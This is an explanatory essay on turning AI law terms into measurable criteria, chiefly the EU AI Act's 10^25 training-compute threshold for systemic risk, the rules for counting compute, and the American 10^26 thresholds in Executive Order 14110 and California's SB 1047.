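# Turning legal and policy terms about AI into measurable technical criteria

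## How a legal term becomes something that can be measured

Operationalisation means turning a term in a law or policy into a quantity or test that someone can check. Laws on artificial intelligence contain many terms that need this. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) if those models carry "systemic risk". Several American laws apply specifically to "frontier models", roughly the most capable models of their time. Other texts require "adequate safeguards" or "appropriate accuracy". A company cannot tell from such phrases alone whether a duty applies to its product, nor can a regulator tell whether the company has met it. Somebody has to choose what to measure, how to measure it and the value at which the law takes effect.

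Social scientists have long had to turn abstract concepts into measurable ones, since intelligence and social class cannot be measured directly. In AI governance, this became a named task only recently. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) sorted the technical work that supports governance into six capacities: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation and monitoring of the AI ecosystem. They define operationalisation as translating ethical principles, legal duties and policy goals into concrete procedures and technical standards, which are documents from standards bodies that specify requirements, test methods or processes. They worry that people without technical expertise will write requirements that do nothing or cause harm. For example, if a licensing scheme requires a safety evaluation before a product goes on sale,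 but the available evaluations are weak, the scheme makes the product no safer and gives the public a false sense of security. One of the research questions they leave open is which properties of an AI system, if any, reliably indicate risk.

### Training a model and testing it

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a present-day AI model as trained parameters and an architecture. The parameters are numbers, often billions of them, and the architecture is the set of calculations that uses them to turn an input into an output. An AI system is the model plus other components, including the user interface. The difference can decide a case, as when a Chinese court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat over obscene material. The court placed the fault with the system, not the underlying model, because components outside the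 model had led it to produce the material.

Training sets a model's parameters. A computer runs the model on examples, calculates how far the outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the parameters slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in this process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), regardless of how fast the computer performs them. A developer can estimate it before training begins.

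Most testing happens once the model is finished. Testers give it tasks and score the results, often on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that allows comparison between models. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Clearer instructions, more attempts or access to software tools can turn a failure into a pass. A legislator can learn more about behaviour from a test score than from the figure available earlier, which reveals little, but the score arrives late and varies with the tester's effort.

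### Six steps, and a speed limit

Turning a worry into a legal consequence takes several separate decisions, which are easier to see in road traffic than in AI. The example below uses Montana's speed limit for interstate highways outside large towns, as listed in *Montana's Speeding Laws and Ticket Penalties*.

| Step | What someone has to settle | Dangerous driving |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Which harm the lawmakers want to prevent | Deaths and injuries on the road |
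| Regulated property | Which feature of a thing or an act brings the harm about | Dangerous driving |
| Indicator | Which observable sign stands in for that property | Speed |
| Measuring procedure | Who measures, with what, when and how | A police officer takes a radar reading of a passing car |
| Threshold | At what value the law takes effect | 80 miles per hour |
| Consequence | What follows for whoever crosses the line | A fine |

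A proxy is an indicator that stands in for something nobody can measure directly, and most of the meaning is lost in the substitution. Speed, as a proxy for dangerous driving, is connected to crashes, but a Federal Highway Administration review of research based on data from the 1990s and earlier lists it as a factor in only 30 percent of fatal crashes and 12 percent of all crashes. Radar doesn't flag a drunk driver at 60, while a sober, attentive driver at 85 on an empty, dry road gets a fine.

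A good indicator can fail if the procedure for measuring it is flawed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case that Human Rights Watch reported from Britain, where the Universal Credit system sets a person's benefits partly by monthly income. Income was a reasonable indicator, but the software added up wages over the wrong window, a one-month period that began when the person made the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

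The last step, which sets what happens when a system crosses the threshold, determines how much care the earlier steps need. A rough indicator is enough if the result is filling in a form, but every earlier mistake becomes serious if the result is that a product cannot go on sale.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers do not always put a number in the law. A rule, or bright-line rule, is a legal norm whose content lawmakers fix in advance, such as "No more than 80 miles per hour," which a driver can check on the dashboard. A standard, or open-textured standard, gets its content when a court or an official applies it to a case, so a driver told to "drive at a reasonable speed" may learn only afterwards what that required.

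Montana has tried both a standard and a rule for speeding. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) required a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", and told drivers to consider traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the road surface and the view ahead, among other things. That list covers far more of what makes driving dangerous than any number could. But a driver in the Montana Supreme Court's *State v. Stanko* argued that the law gave no fair notice of the speed at which he broke it, and the court agreed by four votes to three. In a second ruling that month, the Montana Supreme Court (1998) repeated its holding that the provision was "void for vagueness on its face". The state's attorney general immediately said he would ask for a limit of 75 mph on the interstates, according to Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says*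 (1998). Montana now has both fixed limits and a duty to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed, so a driver doing 75 in thick fog can violate the standard while staying within the limit. American laws on frontier AI combine rules and standards in a similar way.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

When an AI law or company policy sets a threshold, it usually applies to one of three quantities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) orders these quantities by how far they are from harm.

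A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty applies. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the high-impact capabilities that count as systemic risk. Compute is only an indirect measure of potential harm, because it relies on the tendency of more compute to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires more safeguards, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Capability is more closely related to harm than compute is, but it does damage only if somebody wants to use it and can access the model, and society is unprepared. A risk threshold accounts for these conditions by setting a likelihood and severity of harm above which nobody may go ahead.

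Other industries have numerical risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. For AI, they could offer only a template, in which the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Nobody can yet estimate such likelihoods reliably.

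The closer a quantity is to harm, the harder it is to measure. Anyone with the records can add up compute, but measuring capability takes a laboratory and some judgement, and estimating risk requires forecasting how people will behave. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that compute should filter out models that need no further attention, while capability should determine when a developer must add safeguards. For now, risk estimates should mainly help in setting the capability thresholds. This division is sensible as long as compute is used only for initial screening, but once a legislature adopts a compute threshold for that purpose, people can easily come to treat it as the definition of danger.

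### Catching too much and too little

Any definition will misclassify some cases. It is over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulating to serve the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases the law was meant to cover. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) ties both faults to legal principles. Over-inclusion violates proportionality, the principle that a measure should go no further than its objective requires, and under-inclusion makes the law ineffective. Schuett also says a definition should be precise, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply and able to survive technical progress. These demands conflict, because the definition that is easiest to apply seldom classifies cases best.

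Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 models exist and 5 of them are dangerous. A compute threshold catches 6 models, of which 3 are dangerous. It has then caught 3 of the 15 harmless models, an over-inclusion rate of 20 percent, and missed 2 of the 5 dangerous ones, an under-inclusion rate of 40 percent. Both rates can change if the legislature moves the threshold.

| Line (invented figures) | Models caught | Dangerous models among them | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed |
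|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 3 | 2 | 1 of 15 (7%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Original | 6 | 3 | 3 of 15 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Lower | 10 | 4 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Lowering the line halves the share of dangerous models that fall below it and doubles the share of harmless ones above it. Raising it does the reverse. No position improves both figures, because compute is an imperfect indicator of danger, and some harmless models used more of it than some dangerous ones. With a better indicator, a line that also had 6 models above it might include all 5 dangerous ones and one harmless one. It would then miss no dangerous models and wrongly include 7 percent of the harmless ones.

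The error rate also depends on the denominator. An opponent of the law can correctly say that half of the 6 models the original line catches are harmless, while a supporter can correctly say that the line leaves 80 percent of harmless models alone. The example also assumes a list of which 5 models are dangerous, which no regulator has and which would make a proxy unnecessary.

A threshold's error rates can also change over time, even if the threshold doesn't. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts that commercially available computers soon exceeded the threshold, that the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and that the unit of measurement itself eventually became useless. A compute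 threshold for AI can have the opposite problem and miss dangerous models, if better training methods produce them with less compute than the threshold specifies.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it claims to capture. This is a separate issue from where to draw the line, which the error rates address. Jacobs and Wallach use the word "construct" for an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. "Systemic risk" is also a construct. People infer constructs from things they can observe, such as status from income, and this always requires assumptions. For example, income understates the status of an artist with a large fortune and almost no income.

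Reliability is distinct from validity. A measure is reliable if it gives the same answer when the thing it measures has not changed. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness, and 96 the next year. No teacher changes that much in a year, so the model was unreliable.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models that serve as judges, distinguishes random from systematic measurement error. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with height. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, ĥₙ = h + εₙ, and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. Their second example is the heights people report on dating websites. Both men and women exaggerate, men more often and by more, so collecting more profiles does not correct the average. Any law that relies on figures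 supplied by the regulated company risks the same kind of error.

Validity has seven aspects in their account and is always a matter of degree. A measure should look plausible (face validity) and cover the whole of the construct and nothing else (content validity). It should agree with established measures of the same thing (convergent validity) without accidentally tracking something different (discriminant validity). It should help predict related facts that did not go into it (predictive validity) and support reasonable hypotheses about the construct (hypothesis validity). Consequential validity concerns what happens to people when someone acts on the measurements.

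A measure used in American healthcare fails on several counts. Some hospital programmes offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and they choose patients with software that predicts future costs as a stand-in for needs. But people with poor access to care have low costs, however ill they are. A study by Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18 percent of the patients one such model picked were Black, and that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Cost had seemed a harmless substitute for need, and it was already in the records.

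Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as a new crime. Any other tool built on arrests will tend to agree with it, but this is weak evidence that either measures crime accurately, since both miss crimes that led to no arrest and count mistaken arrests. Agreement between two AI benchmarks that share a flaw would be similarly weak evidence.

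COMPAS also started an argument about fairness that better measurement could not settle. Critics showed that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker answered that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in either group. Both claims were true, and mathematicians have shown that no such tool can satisfy both demands when the underlying rates differ between the groups. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about what fairness means, and that the formulas hid this from the people with most at stake. Some disputes over AI thresholds are probably similar, with experts defending different numbers because they mean different things by "systemic" or "adequate". Construct validity has so far received limited attention in AI evaluation, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026).

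### Goodhart's law

A measure that is valid when a law takes effect can lose its validity because of the law. Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". When school districts used pupils' test scores to decide which teachers to keep, teachers taught to the test and some schools manipulated the scores. The scores had given some information about teaching when little depended on them. Speed limits can have a similar but milder effect. Reason's *I Can't Drive 65* quotes one driver, the writer Walter Kirn, who recalled adjusting his speed to the conditions when Montana had no numerical limit. Once the state set a limit of 75, he said, he "treated 75 as a new minimum", day or night, rain or shine.

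*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that a definition is especially vulnerable when it uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, because it can stop serving its purpose if either proxy fails. Measuring risk directly does not remove the incentive to game the definition. Koessler and colleagues expect that a risk threshold would tempt companies to produce artificially low risk estimates, and such estimates are easier to manipulate than a count of the compute used.

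Even a count of compute can be ambiguous. Modern systems often involve several rounds of data preparation and training, and Reuel and colleagues found it unclear in 2024 whether the compute used for auxiliary processes belonged in the total. A developer has a reason to leave it out if including it would push the total over a threshold.

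## The European Union's training-compute line for "systemic risk"

The AI Act links "systemic risk" to a count of arithmetic operations through three definitions in Article 3. A general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", handle a wide range of tasks and fit into many downstream products. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ..." (quoted in the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*). Systemic risk is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be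 able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models.

Article 51(1) puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because high-impact capabilities are enough on their own, a model can be classified without meeting much of the definition of systemic risk. Nobody has to show that it reaches many people or could damage public health. Harm is considered only if the provider raises it in its defence.

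Article 51(2) then uses compute as a proxy for capability, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The presumption holds unless the provider proves otherwise. A provider above the threshold must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, even if no one has yet shown what the model can do.

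In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) say legislators probably chose 10^25 to capture the models that were most advanced when the Act was drafted. The researchers regard compute as the best proxy available before a model's release, partly because outsiders can check it without seeing the model. More compute also costs more, so the duties fall on well-funded companies.

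The threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations, but the Commission reads high-impact capabilities as a level that will rise as the leading models improve. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If a leading developer's largest run used exactly 10^25 operations, fourfold annual growth would bring its largest run to 1.6 × 10^26 two years later. A new model at the threshold would then have a sixteenth of the leader's compute. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Delegated acts are secondary legislation adopted under a power in the original law, so the Commission can change the number without reopening the AI Act. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary, but it can judge when that is.

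### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. A provider can learn this before training starts, since companies reserve chips and plan the work in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore call for an estimate before the large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. The provider reports the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it made the estimate. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, because later training also counts.

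The Commission learns from an early notification that a large model is coming, but little about how dangerous it will be. Erben and colleagues suggest following the notification with a more detailed report when training ends and another once the model is final.

The provider can contest the classification in the same notification. It must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks despite meeting the threshold. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. To support this argument, the provider should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the training data and anything else that affects capability.

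The provider carries the burden of proof, and the Commission accepts the argument only if it "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider cannot win an exemption by citing its safeguards, however good, because the Commission treats them as a way of meeting the duties.

The duties continue while a provider contests the label. They end when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments, and they can return if the facts change substantially or the provider's information turns out to be wrong. The Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model and impose a fine, and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition.

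Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, this route should become easier to use each year. A new model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations is further behind the leaders now than a model trained with the same amount of compute was in 2023, so its provider has a better argument that it doesn't "match or exceed" them. But each provider has to make that argument separately and comply while it waits for a decision.

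### Counting from the architecture and from the hardware

The Commission lets providers choose between two methods of estimating compute, or use another if it is accurate enough. The architecture-based method works from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For many large language models, it comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments into which software divides text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

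Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training compute is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. Digital Magazin's *Neu*, an article in the German trade press, attributes the same figure to RTR, the Austrian regulator. The figure is almost four times the threshold, so no reasonable error in either input would bring the model below it.

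The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Some newer models use only part of the network for each token, so putting their total parameter count into the formula would overstate the compute.

The hardware-based method works from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, and H is the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. It is always well below 100 percent because chips must wait for data and for each other. The first three quantities appear in purchase records and product specifications. Utilisation depends on how well the engineers ran the job, and outsiders seldom know it.

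One of the Commission's examples shows how much this matters. Model B, an unnamed image generator with a billion parameters, took 200,000 chip-hours to train on A100 chips, according to its developer. The Commission assumed a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and a utilisation of 50 percent, which gives about 10^23 operations. The table below repeats the calculation for other values. It also includes a hypothetical run at the scale of the systemic-risk threshold, which uses 10,000 H100 chips for 25 days, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second.

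| Utilisation | Model B | Invented run on 10,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.5 × 10^22 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 8.6 × 10^22 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The hypothetical training run crosses 10^25 floating-point operations at a utilisation of about 47 percent. With the same chips and electricity bill, a developer would have to notify the Commission at 50 percent utilisation but not at 40 percent. Developers can measure utilisation after training, but have to forecast it beforehand, when the duty to notify may already apply.

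The Commission allows for such difficulties by accepting an estimate that is accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The provider must document its assumptions. This tolerance matters only near the threshold, where it can determine whether a model is reported as above it. Suppose the developer of the invented run expects 40 percent utilisation and reports 8.5 × 10^24, but achieves 50 percent. The true figure is then about 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold yet still within 30 percent of the estimate. The developer should discover this during training, when the duty to monitor compute applies. If it doesn't, a model over the threshold could be reported at anything above roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and still meet the accuracy requirement.

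Erben and colleagues recommended requiring providers to report by both methods, so that a large gap between the results would prompt questions. The Commission left the choice of method to the provider. It counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer cannot reduce its reported total by using low-precision arithmetic, which chips can perform faster.

### What belongs in the total

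Both formulas require someone to decide which computation to include. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and names pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The Commission declined to write a complete list because training methods change quickly. As a general rule, it says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and exclude.

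| Include | May leave out |
|---|---|
| Any computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers during training |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Training a "parent" model from which this one learns by distillation |
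| Generating samples that the developer then discards, if it had to produce them to select the good ones | Failed experiments and exploratory research from which only people learned |
| | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the training total, because the developer could not have found the best 10 without generating the others.

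Developers have much less compute to count when they use distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. This passes on some of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. As an invented example, suppose a developer uses a 405-billion-parameter parent to write 1 trillion tokens of private training data, then trains an 8-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens, including those. Training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Generating the data takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or another 8.1 × 10^23. The student's total is about 1.5 × 10^24, well below the threshold. This total excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train a parent of Llama's size, although the student owes part of its ability to them. The developer would have had to count the parent's training if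 it had copied the parent's parameters.

One practical reason for the exemption is that the parent model may belong to another company that keeps its compute figures secret. But the exemption rewards developers for choosing one technical method of gaining capability over another. Erben and colleagues foresaw this problem, arguing that any definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to build models that comply technically but escape its purpose. They expect the definition to need frequent revision. In the meantime, the Commission can designate an unusually capable distilled model under Annex XIII if it is aware of the model.

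### The lower threshold of 10^23

The Act sets no numerical threshold for a "general-purpose AI model", the broader class whose providers must supply documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's guidelines give an indicative criterion, which a model meets if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or produce images or video from text. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

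Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission wanted a single figure that reflected both size and data, so it looked at how much compute developers had used for models of about that size and proposed 10^22 in its consultation draft. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the draft also treated the criterion as a rebuttable presumption. In the final version, the Commission raised the figure to 10^23 and dropped the presumption. It explains that several of the smaller models behind its first figure came from universities and research non-profits, and that these were not representative of what it decided the Act should cover.

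Compute follows size only loosely among the eight models it kept. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the number in the recital, but its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training compute of 7.5 × 10^22 operations falls below the criterion. Model C is above the criterion at 1.3 × 10^23 operations because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, although it has only 600 million parameters, fewer than the number in the recital.

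When the compute criterion and the Act's wording conflict, the Commission follows the wording. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets the criterion, since it produces text and used ten times the required compute. But it is not a general-purpose model if transcribing speech is all it does competently. The same goes for models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs. A chess or weather model trained with the same compute does not meet the criterion because it generates none of the listed kinds of output. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

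This makes the lower threshold a much weaker legal device than 10^25. A company with a narrow model can disregard 10^23 after honestly assessing what the model does, whereas a company above 10^25 has to notify the Commission and, to avoid the systemic-risk classification, persuade it that the model poses no such risk. The lower threshold's count also covers only computation that directly updates parameters, so it leaves out synthetic data generation, which the cumulative total for systemic risk includes.

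### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies train existing models further for their own purposes. The Commission considers such a company the provider of a new model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is again based on compute, and is met when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

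A fraction makes sense because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when a model has more parameters. A fixed number would catch small changes to large models and miss thorough changes to small ones. To reach a third for Llama 3.1 405B, a company would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations on the modification, which is more than the Act requires for a presumption of systemic risk. The presumption would then apply to the modified model too, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

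If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. For very large models, this oddly results in a lower limit for companies that lack the original figure. A company that knows Llama's training compute can use up to 1.3 × 10^25 operations to modify it, while a company without that figure can use only 3.3 × 10^24.

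In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The one-third criterion may be too high to capture important changes. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that improved its reasoning, which equals a quarter of the compute used before that stage. An outside company that did the same training on the earlier model would have made it markedly better at reasoning while staying below one third. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

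By contrast, anything the original developer does to its model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, counts as part of the same model and adds to that model's training-compute total.

### Pressure to change the number

Less than two weeks after the Commission published its guidelines, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were already pushing to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, also supported revising the number, along with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. Article 52 already contains such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted one that was easier to use. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to handle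 the question separately from its broader effort to simplify digital law.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, which would have excluded Llama 3.1 405B. They thought 10^25 captured older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and more models than regulators could examine properly. They see better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, because models can then reach the same ability with less compute. Their reasons to raise it are that regulators have limited staff and that society may learn to cope with a level of ability that once seemed dangerous.

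Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues advise, it has to rise with the largest training runs. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports this aim. But a model that could help someone cause a disaster in 2024 can still do so when better models exist, and covering every model with that ability requires a threshold that falls as methods improve. The French and German demand fits the first aim, though its stated purpose was to spare companies.

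A formula could set the threshold instead of occasional political decisions. Erben and colleagues suggest tying it to the largest known training run, perhaps at a tenth of that run's compute, or reviewing the number twice a year. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. The drawback of a formula is that a company planning a model could not be sure whether the model would exceed the threshold, since a competitor's larger run could raise it.

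The Commission's plans for the threshold were unclear in early 2026. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document gave lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. But the headline of *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), on the same document, lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

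The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, its online text of the provision as consolidated on 27 July 2026. An amending regulation that took effect that day postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. On 29 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, there were two sets. The first concerned safety and security, including independent outside evaluations, protection of models against attack, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers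 of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and also asked how they complied with copyright law. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

Mondaq mentions no question about training compute and no provider that had rebutted the presumption. This is only weak evidence that no provider has done so, because providers contest their classification in correspondence with the Commission, under rules that protect business secrets, and a successful challenge could go unannounced.

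By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, after safety incidents at both companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. These questions concern the conduct of companies whose models are clearly among the most advanced. The question of whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class arises for providers near the threshold, and the Commission depends on them to report their own figures.

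In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, several civil society groups object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on such self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about compute use. Erben and colleagues had already examined how this might work. Officials could estimate the size of a training run from cloud companies' records, or open an inquiry when a model performs unusually well for its declared compute. Employees could also report false figures if the law protected them. But Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act gives the Commission authority to obtain the cloud companies' data.

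## American frontier AI laws: fixed numbers and open standards

American lawmakers also use training compute to identify the most capable models. The threshold is usually 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and a developer above it has no procedure for showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. The number has barely changed since a presidential order introduced it in 2023, but the duties attached to it have changed a great deal. The laws combine this fixed rule with open standards, because the duties often depend on words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "material".

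### A presidential order with two definitions

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". It defined them twice, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts. The first definition depended on what a model could do. It covered broadly capable models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and showed "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. One example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts who want to make biological or nuclear weapons. A model that could do such things met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to try to stop users from asking for them.

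Few companies could have said with confidence whether their models posed a "serious risk". The order therefore told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. In the meantime, it supplied a second definition that covered any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

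The order also set a threshold for computing clusters, the groups of linked machines on which developers train models. It applied to clusters in a single data centre with very fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the 10^26 threshold was higher than any existing model had reached. Crossing it is a stronger reason to want information about a model than to think the model dangerous, and the main consequence under the order was a report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's current law uses the same number.

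### SB 1047 and "reasonable care"

California's legislature had already borrowed the number for SB 1047, a 2024 bill on what it called "covered models". The version the state senate passed in May covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or if it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test was meant to catch later models that reached the same ability with less compute.

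After companies and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced the performance test with a cost test. Under the final text, a model was covered only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The performance test had been an alternative to the operations threshold and would have brought in more models as methods improved, whereas the cost test was an additional requirement that would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper.

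Suppose a developer rents H100 chips and achieves 40 percent utilisation. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs $176 million and meets the law's cost test. At $1.40, it costs $98 million and the law does not cover the model, even though the model is the same.

The final bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. An earlier version had the same compute threshold but no cost threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so this test also became narrower.

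The bill required developers of covered models to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms. It defined these as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from listed causes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other harms of similar severity. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in American negligence law, where a court asks after an accident what a careful person would have done.

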